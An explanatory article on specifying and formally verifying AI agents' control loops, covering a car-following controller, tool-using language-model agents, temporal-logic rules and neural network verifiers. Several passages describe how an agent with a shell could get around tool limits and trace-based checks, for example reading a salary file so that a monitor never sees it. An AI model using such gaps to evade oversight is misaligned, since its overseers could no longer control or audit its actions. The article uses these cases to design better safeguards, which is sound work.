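# Specifying what an AI agent can do, and proving that its control loop never fails

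## What a proof about an agent's control loop would have to show

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. Examples include a cruise controller that reads the distance to the car ahead and sets the acceleration, and a language model that reads the output of one computer command and writes the next. The control loop is the cycle in which the agent acts, its action changes the surroundings, and it chooses again based on a new observation.

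An agent's policy is the function that turns observations into actions. Engineers once wrote policies by hand, as formulas or rules. Many newer policies are neural networks, which get their behaviour from training, and reading a network's numerical weights does not reveal what it will do in an untried situation. Tests check its behaviour only in a sample of situations. Formal verification aims for something stronger, a mathematical proof that a precisely described system has a stated property. For a control loop, the property people most want is that it never fails, and much of the work is defining "never" and "fails" precisely enough to prove this.

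### The loop as a recurrence

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) defines an agent as a set of actions and a policy. It defines the environment as a set of states and a function that maps each state and action to a set of possible next states. The set of actions is the action space, which contains everything the agent can output at a stated level of description. The function is the environment model, and it returns a set because the environment can respond to the same action in several ways. For example, a gust of wind may or may not arrive, and the agent usually cannot see enough to know which.

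Sensors add uncertainty of their own. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, therefore feeds the policy a reading that differs from the true state by an error within known limits. Put together, one pass through the loop at time step t is

oₜ ∈ O(sₜ),  aₜ = π(oₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ∈ F(sₜ, aₜ).

Here sₜ is the state, meaning everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. O(sₜ) is the set of readings the sensors might return in that state, π is the policy, aₜ is the action and F is the environment model. A trace is the record of one run, with its states, actions and results in order.

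Language-model agents fit the same scheme. Their tools are programs that the model can call, for instance to look up or cancel a reservation. *Soteria* (2026), a paper on safe planning for these agents, defines a trace as a list of tool calls with their arguments and returned results. A call changes the state of the environment unless it only reads data. *AutoSpec* (2026) adds a timestamp and a snapshot of the state to each event.

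An agent differs from a car in two ways that matter for proof. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the policy reads the task and the entire history of actions and observations, then draws the next action at random from a probability distribution. The history can in principle be counted as part of the state, but the randomness is a problem. A proof that something never happens has to cover every action the policy might draw, and a language model ordinarily gives every possible next piece of text some positive probability. Unless the sampler discards the unlikely ones, the proof has to cover almost anything the tools will accept.

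### A car that follows another

A car with a learned controller, driving behind another car on a straight lane, has all these parts on a small scale. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use it as their running example. Let p be the gap between the cars and v the closing speed, positive when the gap is shrinking. The car in front keeps a constant speed. Every T seconds the controller reads p and v and picks an acceleration a, anywhere from −B, the strongest braking, to A, the strongest acceleration. The car holds that acceleration until the next decision. The state is the pair (p, v), the action space is the interval from −B to A, and school mechanics supplies the environment model:

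next p = p − vT − ½aT²,  next v = v + aT.

If the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for half a second reduces the gap to 14.75 metres and raises the closing speed to 11 metres per second. Failure means that the gap, p, reaches zero at any moment, including between decisions. A car that touches the bumper ahead and drops back before the controller's next decision has therefore still crashed.

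In this version the environment model returns a single next state. Teuber and colleagues let the next decision come at any moment up to T seconds later, so their model returns a curve of possible next states. If the front car were free to brake, the set of possible states would be larger still. The controller may have other aims, such as saving energy or not falling behind. These aims are the reason for training a network, since a controller that always braked as hard as possible would avoid the crash without any learning.

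### "Never", and two weaker claims

Write I for the set of permitted starting states and U for the set of forbidden states. "The loop never fails" then means:

for every starting state s₀ in I, every time step t, and every trace s₀, s₁, …, sₜ that the recurrence allows, sₜ lies outside U.

The same claim can be stated in terms of sets, which is closer to what verification programs compute. Let R₀ be I, and let Rₜ₊₁ be the set of all states that one pass through the loop can produce from a state in Rₜ. These are the reachable sets, and the loop never fails if none of them contains a state in U.

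The definition has to restrict the starting states, because no controller can save a car that begins one metre behind another and closes at thirty metres per second. It gives the environment's responses no weights, so a gust that comes once in a century counts as much as a daily breeze, and a proof doesn't cover responses that the model omits. The definition also sets no time limit, and without one, no algorithm can decide for every loop whether it meets the definition. Akintunde and colleagues show this by building loops that imitate an arbitrary computer program, with the contents of the program's memory stored in two real numbers of the state. The loop enters a certain region exactly when the program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. The construction works even with piecewise-linear functions and an environment that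 has only one response to each action. Particular loops can still have proofs for all time, usually by way of an invariant, which is a condition that every step preserves.

A common weaker goal is to prove that the loop does not fail in its first k steps. Whether this holds is decidable for the class of systems that Akintunde and colleagues study. Tool builders also compete on this kind of problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of verification programs in which one task is a cruise controller. The front car suddenly slows down, and the program has to show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. With a decision every tenth of a second, k is 50. The required distance grows with the rear car's speed, so the condition is stricter than avoiding contact, but the proof does not rule out a crash in the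 sixth second. Teuber and colleagues object for this reason, arguing that the safety of a cruise controller must not depend on the length of the trip.

The other way to weaken the claim is to keep it about the long run but require only that the probability of entering U be at most some small number ε. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for language-model agents, includes such bounds among its safety properties. It writes them in a probabilistic version of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Such a bound is meaningful only once someone specifies a probability distribution over starting states and responses, and whether the bound applies per decision, task, hour or mile. A controller that decides ten times a second and fails with independent probability one in a million at each decision has about a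 3.5 per cent chance of failing within an hour.

A controller can fail rarely and still be far from provably safe. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in wind, and it performed very well on average. Using their proof tool, they then found that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not cope with certain unlikely gusts. An operator who trusted the wind statistics might reasonably fly with it anyway, but one who needed it never to fail could not.

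### What counts as failing

So far failure has meant entering a forbidden state. People also say that an agent has failed when it gets stuck or does not obey a command to stop, and these failures do not all have the same logical form. In the 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of property in the theory of concurrent programs. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) still treats its definitions as standard. If a trace violates a safety property, some finite beginning of it already guarantees the violation, whatever comes afterwards. No finite beginning can guarantee that a liveness property will be violated, because the good thing might still happen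 later.

A collision is the plain case of a safety violation: the trace up to the moment when p reaches zero settles the matter.

An agent can get stuck in two ways. One is deadlock, where nothing can change any more, and Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties. The other is to stay busy without getting anywhere, like a coding agent that reruns the same failing test forever. The software newsletter Computer Things points out that a system whose parts are "just spinning in circles" still counts as free of deadlock. Ruling this out means requiring that the agent eventually makes progress. This is a liveness property, because even after a thousand useless rounds the next might succeed. To prove safety, one shows that a condition still holds after every step, while to prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that shrinks with each step and cannot shrink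 forever.

"The agent eventually stops after a stop command" is also a liveness property, and it is nearly useless to the person pressing the button because it sets no deadline. Requiring the agent to stop within k steps of the command makes it a safety property, because a finite stretch of the run is enough to show a violation. Lamport's *Liveness* makes this point with a program that must finish in less than a billion years. To express the deadline in the recurrence, we add to the state a counter that starts at the command and goes up by one at each step. A state is forbidden if the counter has passed k and the agent is still acting. The same method converts most useful liveness requirements into safety requirements. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), for example, sets a fixed number of steps when it requires a system to reach a goal as well as avoid unsafe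 states.

Safety alone is too weak a specification for an agent. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) notes that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. This is not always true in a control loop, where doing nothing is an action and the environment model determines its result. A parked car that stays parked is safe, but a moving car whose controller does nothing keeps closing the gap to whatever is ahead. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so a full specification of a useful agent will normally contain some of each.

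Feng and colleagues give evidence that a list of forbidden actions also misses much of what goes wrong with coding agents. They examined runs in which an agent built on the model GLM-5.3 had produced working software, and had another language model label the security failures. Forbidden actions occurred in 30.00 per cent of the runs. In 56.92 per cent, the agent had omitted a necessary step, such as a check that rejects expired login sessions. Because these runs end, a requirement to complete such a step can be stated as a safety property rather than a liveness property. For example, "No run ends while the secret key is still on the disk" is a safety property that forbids every finished state in which the key remains. A specification over states can express this requirement, unlike a blacklist of single actions.

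### Proofs about the network and proofs about the loop

Whether the car crashes depends on how it moves as well as on what its neural network outputs. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) defines open-loop verification as establishing a relation between the network's inputs and outputs without any feedback. For the car, such a result might be that the network brakes at 3 metres per second squared or harder whenever the gap is under 10 metres and the closing speed is above 5 metres per second. A controller could meet this condition and still crash, because braking at 3 metres per second squared is far too weak when the gap is 5 metres and the closing speed is 20 metres per second.

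Closed-loop verification treats the network and its environment as one system running over time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) substitutes the policy into the equation for the next state, which gives a single map from each state to its successor. The proof concerns repeated application of that map, and the repetition makes it hard because any imprecision about the network's output enters its next input. *Vancomycert* (2026) explains, in a case study of automated drug delivery, that these errors compound and restrict closed-loop verification tools to limited periods of time. Open-loop results remain useful as a component of the proof, for instance when somebody has already proved that every action within certain limits is safe.

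Either kind of proof must cover infinitely many cases. In the cruise-control task of Sasaki and colleagues, the front car starts anywhere between 90 and 110 metres along the road, at any speed from 32 to 32.2. A test follows one trace from a single point in these intervals, while a verifier works on the whole range at once. Akinwande and colleagues describe the usual way to handle the network, which is to bound its output between two linear functions for every input in a given region. For example, the smallest possible network outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For all inputs from −1 to 2, its output lies between 0 and ⅔(x + 1), and anything that follows from these two bounds holds at every point of the interval.

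Because there is slack between the bounds, the verifier computes a set that contains the exact reachable set but is larger. If this larger set avoids the forbidden states, so does the real system, so the method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false property. If the larger set includes a forbidden state, the result is inconclusive, because the real system may never reach that state. A verifier is complete if it proves every true property, which a verifier that relies on a single pair of bounds does not. Akinwande and colleagues note that, for networks in isolation, the best tools recover completeness by splitting the region into smaller pieces and bounding each one separately, which takes more computing time.

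Sampled runs err in the opposite direction because they can miss reachable states, as Everett warns. Even a thousand clean simulations don't prove that the next one will be clean. But simulations are good at finding counterexamples, so CORA, one of the programs in the 2026 comparison, begins with random ones. When a simulated run breaks the specification, CORA checks that run again with its set-based method before reporting a failure, because a numerical simulation only approximates the equations of motion.

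## Describing everything an agent can do

The action space for the car that follows another is every acceleration from −B to A. A language-model agent's action space is less obvious because its output is text, and the same text can be a remark, a command or a program, depending on what receives it. Developers can describe what such an agent can do at five levels, from the text itself to its consequences. A program can easily check the first levels, but people care mostly about the consequences.

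Suppose an office assistant can send e-mail, read and write files, and run commands in a shell, a text interface for starting programs. Its owners want above all to keep salary data inside the company. The table shows what they could write about sending e-mail at each level.

| Level | What the owners write down |
|---|---|
| Raw output | Any string of up to 1,000 tokens |
| Typed tool call | `send_email` takes an address, a text and a list of files |
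| Contract | Before the call, the address is in the company's address book and the files exist; after it, the mail server has accepted the message |
| Trace rule | Once the agent has opened a salary file, it sends nothing to outside addresses |
| Effect | No salary data reach anyone outside the company |

### Raw outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and an output has 1,000 of them, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs. This description of the action space is exact and complete, and a program can check whether an output belongs to the set by counting tokens. But the set does not divide into safe and unsafe strings, because a string has no effect until something acts on it. The string `rm -r reports` deletes a folder if a shell runs it, but is harmless in an e-mail to a colleague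 who asked how to delete a folder.

The raw level is more informative for the car. No acceleration is safe or unsafe in itself either, since full throttle does no harm on an empty road. But accelerations lie on a scale, and a small change in acceleration makes only a small change in where the car ends up, so a verifier can check a whole interval at once. Strings have no comparable scale, and changing one character can completely change what a command does. The command `rm -r tmp/*` empties one folder, while `rm -r tmp /*`, with one extra space, also deletes nearly everything on the machine that the agent has permission to delete.

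### Typed tool calls and the shell

At the next level, the developers list the agent's tools and give each argument a type, such as a number, a date or an e-mail address. Software between the model and the tools rejects any call that does not have the right form. The agent can then take only a few kinds of action, and how much a reviewer learns from this depends on how narrow the argument types are. The reviewer learns little if an e-mail can go to any address, but can check every possible recipient if the developers replace this type with a list of the company's forty customers. In both cases the message can contain any text, since no ordinary type separates a payment reminder from a table of salaries.

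The shell tool takes one argument, a string containing a program. The shell's language has variables, conditions and loops, and a command can write a new program to the disk and start it. The action space of an agent with a shell is therefore the set of all programs. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide any non-trivial question about behaviour for all programs, so no filter can correctly classify every command as harmful or harmless. Lists of forbidden words perform much worse than the theorem requires. If a developer blocks `rm`, the agent can still delete files with `find`, or run a script that assembles a forbidden word from pieces while it runs.

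A shell also lets the assistant bypass the limits on its other tools. It can open the salary file with a shell command instead of `read_file`, and it can send the contents to any address on the internet without calling `send_email`, so the forty-customer list no longer restricts where data can go. An agent's possible actions are the union of what its tools permit, and one general tool is enough to make that union very large.

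Developers can replace the shell with narrow tools such as `list_folder`, `convert_to_pdf` and `count_rows`. They can then describe and test each tool separately, and a reviewer has a short list to read. But the agent cannot do tasks that nobody foresaw. A user who wants 300 photos renamed by date has to wait for a programmer to write a tool, and each new tool adds code to maintain and secure.

Tools can also be broader than they look. A coding agent that has only `write_file` and `run_tests` can run any program by writing it into a test file and then running the tests. `write_file` alone is enough if the agent can write to a folder whose scripts the computer runs at start-up. A reviewer therefore has to consider the tools together as well as one by one.

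When an agent needs to run programs, its developers can keep the shell but run it in an isolated environment that contains a copy of one project folder and has no network connection. They then have to describe only what programs in that environment can reach, not everything the programs can do. If the salary file is not in the copied folder, no command can leak it, provided that the isolation software works.

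### Contracts for single calls

A contract adds conditions on values. Its precondition must be true before a call, and its postcondition is guaranteed to be true afterwards. *Soteria* gives the example of a payment tool whose precondition is a positive amount and a valid payment method, and whose postcondition is that the tool returns a confirmation number.

Research on automated planning has long described actions in this way. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. In the notation of Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, a state s is the set of facts that are true in it, and an action a consists of three sets of facts. The agent can take the action if all the facts in pre(a) are true. The action then removes the facts in del(a) and adds those in add(a), so the next state is

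γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

For a tool that moves a file from folder x to folder y, pre(a) and del(a) both contain "the file is in x", and add(a) contains "the file is in y". Under the contract, every fact it leaves out stays the same. This convention keeps contracts short, but it makes a contract wrong if the developers forget an effect. For example, if a spreadsheet in another folder takes its figures from the file, moving the file breaks the spreadsheet, but a contract that omits this effect implies that the spreadsheet still works.

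A program can test the precondition just before each call and the postcondition just after it. It can also check a plan in advance by working out whether the results of earlier calls guarantee each later call's precondition. *Soteria* does this with Dafny, an automatic program verifier. Both kinds of check require conditions that a program can evaluate, such as "the address is in the address book", which it can look up, rather than "the recipient needs to know this".

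A contract for the shell tool would be too weak to prove anything useful. Its precondition would be that the command is a string, and its postcondition would be that the command, if it finishes, has returned an exit code. The developers could strengthen the precondition to allow only twelve particular commands, but they would then have twelve narrow tools under one name.

A contract applies to each call separately, so it misses harm that comes from a combination of calls. The payroll department may ask the assistant for an average salary, which requires opening the salary file. A customer may ask for an invoice, which requires e-mailing an outside address. Both calls satisfy their contracts, but together they can send the salaries to the customer.

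### Rules over sequences of calls

To exclude such combinations, the specification has to refer to the whole trace. *Soteria* takes its main example from τ²-Airline, a set of test tasks in which an agent serves an airline's customers. Under the airline's policy, the agent may cancel a reservation only if the customer has not yet flown any of its flights. As a rule about the trace, this means that every cancellation must come after a check, for the same reservation, which confirmed that no flight had been flown. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

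∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true.

In words, for every call c to the cancellation tool, there is a call c′ to the checking tool such that c′ comes before c, both calls have the same reservation number, and c′ returned "true". Without the first condition, the agent could cancel first and check later. Without the second, one check that returned "true" would let the agent cancel every reservation. Without the third, the agent could find out that the customer has already flown and cancel anyway.

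The formula still permits something the airline might not want. Suppose the agent checks reservation 7 in the morning and gets "true", then checks again in the afternoon, after the plane has left, and gets "false". If it then cancels the reservation, the morning's check still satisfies the formula. To prevent this, the formula would have to require that the latest check before the cancellation returned "true", or that the check was no more than a few minutes old. Someone comparing the formula with the sentence in the policy could easily miss this problem.

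Another of the airline's rules concerns where a value comes from. The amount of a refund must derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so that the agent cannot make it up:

∀c : Refund. ∃c′ : GetReservation. c′.result ⇝ c.amount ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation.

The arrow ⇝ means that data from the result was used to produce the amount. When the agent's plan is a small program, *Soteria* can check this by recording which calls contributed to each variable's value. The check is harder when the language model writes the amount itself, because a checker can compare the number with the ticket price but cannot trace how the model produced it. The rule also does not guarantee that the amount is correct, since an amount calculated by doubling the ticket price would satisfy it too.

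Temporal logic is a more compact language for many rules of this kind. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe its most common form, linear temporal logic. It starts from atomic propositions, which are simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent is opening a salary file". The usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies" combine them, and four more operators refer to time:

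- ○p: p is true at the next step.
- ♢p: p is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- □p: p is true now and at every later step ("always").
- p U q: q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step until then ("until").

The office assistant's rule from the table becomes □(open_salary ⇒ □¬send_outside). The airline's cancellation rule, for one particular reservation r, becomes

(¬cancel_r U confirmed_r) ∨ □¬cancel_r.

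The part after ∨ is necessary because "until" is true only if the confirmation happens, but a run in which the agent neither checks nor cancels breaks no rule. The formula covers only reservation r, so the airline would need a copy for every reservation. The version with ∀ and ∃ covers them all.

Linear temporal logic originally described runs that go on forever, whereas an agent's task ends. Dantas and colleagues therefore define a plan as a finite sequence of actions and use a variant for finite traces, called LTLf. It has the same symbols, but some formulas mean something different. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to two offices, written □♢O₁ ∧ □♢O₂. On an infinite run, the robot can satisfy this by going back and forth. On a finite trace, □♢O₁ is true only if the robot is in the first office at the last step, because nothing comes after that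 step. The whole formula then requires the robot to end in both offices at once, which is impossible. Copying a formula between the two logics can therefore produce a rule that every run breaks.

A program can check a finite trace of any length against any LTLf formula in one pass. It first turns the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the trace one step at a time. The automaton for the salary rule needs only three states: no salary file opened yet, salary file opened, and rule broken.

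For vehicles and robots, signal temporal logic adds thresholds and time limits. The formula □[0,5](p ≥ 2) means that the gap p to the car ahead stays at two metres or more for the next five seconds. Manganaris and colleagues note that this logic also measures how far a run is from breaking the rule, a number called the robustness. If the smallest gap in those five seconds is 3.5 metres, the robustness is 1.5 metres.

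Trace rules depend on what the trace records. If the assistant opens the salary file through the shell, the trace contains a shell command and no call to `read_file`, so the automaton stays in its first state and allows the next e-mail to a customer. The rules also depend on the tools returning correct answers. If the airline's checking tool returns "true" for a flight that left yesterday, the agent can satisfy the formula and still break the policy.

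The salary rule is also stricter than its purpose requires. After the assistant works out an average for the payroll department, it cannot send an invoice to any customer during the rest of the run. A value-flow rule would forbid only messages that contain salary data, but a checker cannot reliably trace those data if the assistant has put them into its own words.

### From a policy in plain language to formulas

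Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into formulas. Before language models, researchers built translators for structured or controlled English, which allows only certain sentence forms. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) reviews these translators. Some match each instruction to one of several patterns and fill in the blanks. Someone first has to rewrite the policy in the form the translator accepts. A language model accepts the policy as written, but it may return a well-formed formula whose meaning differs from the policy's.

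Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making these agents safe. Their evidence is that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations by language models were semantically correct on one benchmark. Both figures come from Zuo and colleagues and are the scores of two models from 2024.

The benchmark contains 145,918 pairs, each giving a planning problem in English and in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning. The problems are set in three toy worlds, where robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. The model receives the English text and a file that defines the possible actions, and has to write a second file with the objects, the starting state and the goal. Some texts list every fact, while others summarise, for instance by asking for all the blocks to be in a single tower.

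Files with different text can describe the same problem, so Zuo and colleagues turn each file into a graph of objects and facts. They add to the goal every other fact that must be true once the robot reaches it, then look for a way to match the objects that makes the two graphs identical. They prove that this test accepts a pair of files exactly when both describe the same problem.

When GPT-4o wrote the files without any examples, 96.1 per cent had valid syntax and 94.4 per cent described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, scored 34.2 per cent after extra training on the task. The models often declared object types that were missing from the given file, probably because many published versions of these toy worlds include them. This error was not a misunderstanding of the English, and scores rose a great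 deal when the researchers ignored it.

Newer models have largely solved this benchmark. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) used about 60 of its problems in each test and gave each model up to two chances to repair its file after automatic feedback. GPT-5.5 got 93 per cent right without a worked example and 98 per cent with one. Opus 4.7 got all of them right with and without the example.

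Accuracy is harder to judge when problems involve durations and quantities. On these problems, 93 to 100 per cent of the files produced by the same two models passed every automatic check, but only 7 to 25 per cent matched the reference file. A file can differ from the reference and still be faithful to the text, so the true accuracy could be anywhere in a wide range. One of the automatic checks used a language model to compare the file with the English text. In an audit of 24 outputs by the older GPT-4.1-mini, which also served as the checker, the checker's verdict agreed with the human one in only 13.

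A planning problem has a start and a goal but usually no rules about what may happen in between. Temporal logic can express such rules, but *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports much worse results for GPT-4o with it, with 8.3 per cent correct without examples and 14.7 per cent with five. The examples improved the model's grammar more than its accuracy. Most often, it wrote a valid formula but used proposition names that did not match the ones provided or did not exist.

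A wrong name can be worse than a formula that fails to load. Suppose the airline's tool is `cancel_reservation` and the translated rule begins □(cancel_booking ⇒ …). No call ever makes "cancel_booking" true, so every trace satisfies the rule, and the checker reports perfect compliance even when the agent cancels reservations it shouldn't. A simple program can catch invented names by looking them up in the list of tools, but it cannot catch one existing name used in place of another. Rosa and colleagues run a check of this kind on their planning files.

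Current models do better on rules as well. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested several with a few examples in the prompt and no special training, and they had perfect or nearly perfect scores on most requirements. They did well when a requirement separated cleanly into a trigger, a response and a period of time. They kept failing on a few requirements, which were not always the ones that looked difficult to people. Some of the scores allow three or five attempts, which overstates how well the models do, because a user without the correct formula cannot tell which attempt is right.

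Accuracy is also hard to measure. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) covers translation into a logic for what groups of agents can achieve together. When a language model generates its own names for propositions, a correct formula can share no words with the reference formula, and there is no common model of the world in which to compare the two. The paper therefore counts exact matches and uses another language model to judge the rest.

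If a translator gets each rule right 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a policy with fifty rules entirely right only 36 per cent of the time. *Soteria* uses a language model only for the first draft. People then inspect every contract and formula and write the missing ones by hand. They also go through the policy clause by clause to check that each rule has at least one formula if it concerns a change to stored data and the tool calls show whether the agent obeyed it. For example, a clause about cancelling reservations needs a formula, but one about a friendly tone does not. Careful checking is worthwhile because the same formulas apply to every customer's request.

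This procedure is better at finding missing formulas than wrong ones. The cancellation rule that accepts an outdated check would pass, because the clause has a formula. To catch wrong formulas, the checkers can invent a few short traces that the policy clearly forbids, including one in which the plane leaves between the check and the cancellation, and use a program to find which of them the formula allows.

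### Effects in the world

The effect that matters for the car is that the gap stays above zero, which is easy to write down. For the office assistant, the effect that matters is that no salary data reach anyone outside the company. A program can check part of this by comparing files and databases before and after a run, or by searching outgoing messages for figures from the salary file. It cannot check whether a colleague forwards an internal message, or whether a customer can work out a salary from the hourly rates on an invoice, because these depend on people and systems the company has no data about.

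The effect that people most want to guarantee is broader still, namely that the agent does no harm anywhere. In the discussion of Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay sceptical of such guarantees, one supporter of verified software explained why nobody can write this down. A program can carry a proof that it never writes outside its own memory, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Such a proof covers every input that anyone might send, but it concerns one known program. Now suppose that the program must also never send a series of ordinary requests that happens to set off an unknown bug in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet. The specification would have to begin with

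for every system m that the agent's actions might reach, …

and nobody has a list of these systems, let alone their code or a definition of harm for each of them. It is possible to specify that the agent affects nothing at all, but then it cannot send an e-mail. The commenter added that database servers are the easy case because their behaviour is exact. The same requirement for a piece of synthetic DNA would have to cover all the ways in which it might affect human biology.

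The other side replied that people can instead write down what they allow. Computers and machines would then refuse any AI system's request that comes without a proof that it obeys these rules. A DNA synthesiser does not need a formula for "harmless" if it makes only sequences that a responsible body has approved and signed. A program can check a signature, or whether the office assistant's database query is one of twelve permitted forms with a customer number filled in.

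This reply is right about what a program can check, but it does not answer the example. The requests that crash the MySQL server are ordinary, so a sensible list would include them and the server would still crash. The list does reduce the number of different actions that somebody has to examine for harm. The server's owner would have to deal with the rest of the problem, and could try to prove that the server withstands every possible request. This is again a statement about one known program, so people can specify it, but such a proof protects only the systems whose owners have done this work.

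Other researchers have tried to avoid listing harms by measuring how much an agent changes its environment overall. One measure penalises an agent for making previously reachable states unreachable, and another for reducing the ability to achieve other goals. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, objects that these measures work only in simple settings such as grid worlds, where the agent moves around a small board. They require somebody to observe the state of the environment, which is not possible for an agent on the open internet.

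Osogami proposes regulating agents by their sequences of actions, because developers know the action space when they build the agent and the agent can record its own actions. Developers would submit a list of the actions the agent may take by itself, the largest number it may take in a row before a human steps in, and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. In the simplest version, a regulator allows sequences of T actions once experience has shown that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk from any normal starting state. Osogami considers an agent not yet fit for deployment if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can ensure that single actions are safe.

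Moving from T − 1 to T assumes that the longer sequences will be similar to the shorter ones, which may not hold. With twenty possible actions, there are twenty times as many sequences of length T as of length T − 1, and some harms appear only at the last action. For example, opening the salary file and writing to a customer are each safe alone, so the leak first appears when the agent does both, at length two. Osogami offers the rule as a baseline for further research and intends it to slow the growth of autonomy. The rule does not yet cover separate agents whose actions combine by chance.

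The rule also depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests ignoring single tokens and counting only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to other systems. A limit of ten such actions is a real restriction for an agent with narrow tools, but an agent with a shell can use one action to start a program that sends a million requests.

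## Proving safety for a limited number of steps

A list of an agent's possible actions doesn't show which one the agent will choose in a given situation. When the policy is a neural network, determining this for a whole region of situations requires a proof about the network's outputs.

### Bounding the output of a network

Many learned controllers consist of ReLU neurons (the letters stand for "rectified linear unit"). A ReLU neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Write ReLU(z) for the larger of z and 0. Two such neurons are enough to show how a verifier works. Let the network have one input x and the output

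u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

If x is positive, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, which the formula subtracts. The output equals the input in both cases, but a verifier has to establish this by calculation. Suppose it must prove that u differs from x by at most 0.1 for every x from −1 to 1.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Both neurons receive a number between −1 and 1, so both output a number between 0 and 1, and u lies between −1 and 1. Since x has the same range, u − x lies between −2 and 2. This bound is correct but useless for the task. The method does not account for how u depends on x, so its upper bound of 2 combines u = 1 with x = −1, which no input produces.

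Linear bounds preserve part of this dependence. For a neuron whose input z can be anything from a negative number l to a positive number h, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives the bounds

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l),

where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. With l = −1, h = 1 and α = ½, they become

½x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ ½x + ½  and  −½x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −½x + ½.

The upper bound on the first neuron minus the lower bound on the second gives the largest possible u, x + ½. The opposite combination gives the smallest, x − ½. So u − x lies between −½ and ½. This range is four times tighter than before, but still too loose to prove the property.

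The remaining error comes from neurons whose input can have either sign. Branch-and-bound removes it by treating the two signs as separate cases. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x and the second exactly 0, so u − x = 0. If x ≤ 0, the outputs are exactly 0 and −x, and again u − x = 0. The two cases cover every input, so the verifier has proved the property.

In this small network, one split settles both neurons. In a larger one, most of the other neurons stay undecided, so the verifier computes new linear bounds for each case, drops the cases it has proved and splits the rest again. It can instead cut the input region into pieces rather than split a neuron. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once, which is largely why current verifiers are fast.

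### What an exact answer costs

With n undecided neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases. Thirty can give about a billion cases, and three hundred about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most cases early, but no known method does so for every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who introduced the early verifier Reluplex, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within other given limits, for instance an output that breaks the property.

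The connection with NP-completeness is that ReLU neurons can do logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. A network can therefore check a long list of conditions of the form "a or b or c", and further neurons can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Asking whether any input passes every check is then the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. It is easy to confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. Finding one, or showing that there is none, may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

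This describes the worst case. The amount of computation for a particular network depends largely on how many neurons are undecided in the region of interest. Akinwande and colleagues report that only 7 of one controller's 500 neurons were undecided when they first computed its reachable sets.

The yearly competition VNN-COMP, which concerns networks in isolation, gives an idea of the network sizes that researchers now attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 sets. The 2026 networks range from about 100 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, with 18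 problems and an average time limit of 20 minutes per problem. Several other image classifiers have between 2 and 4 million parameters, and most of the networks that control something are much smaller.

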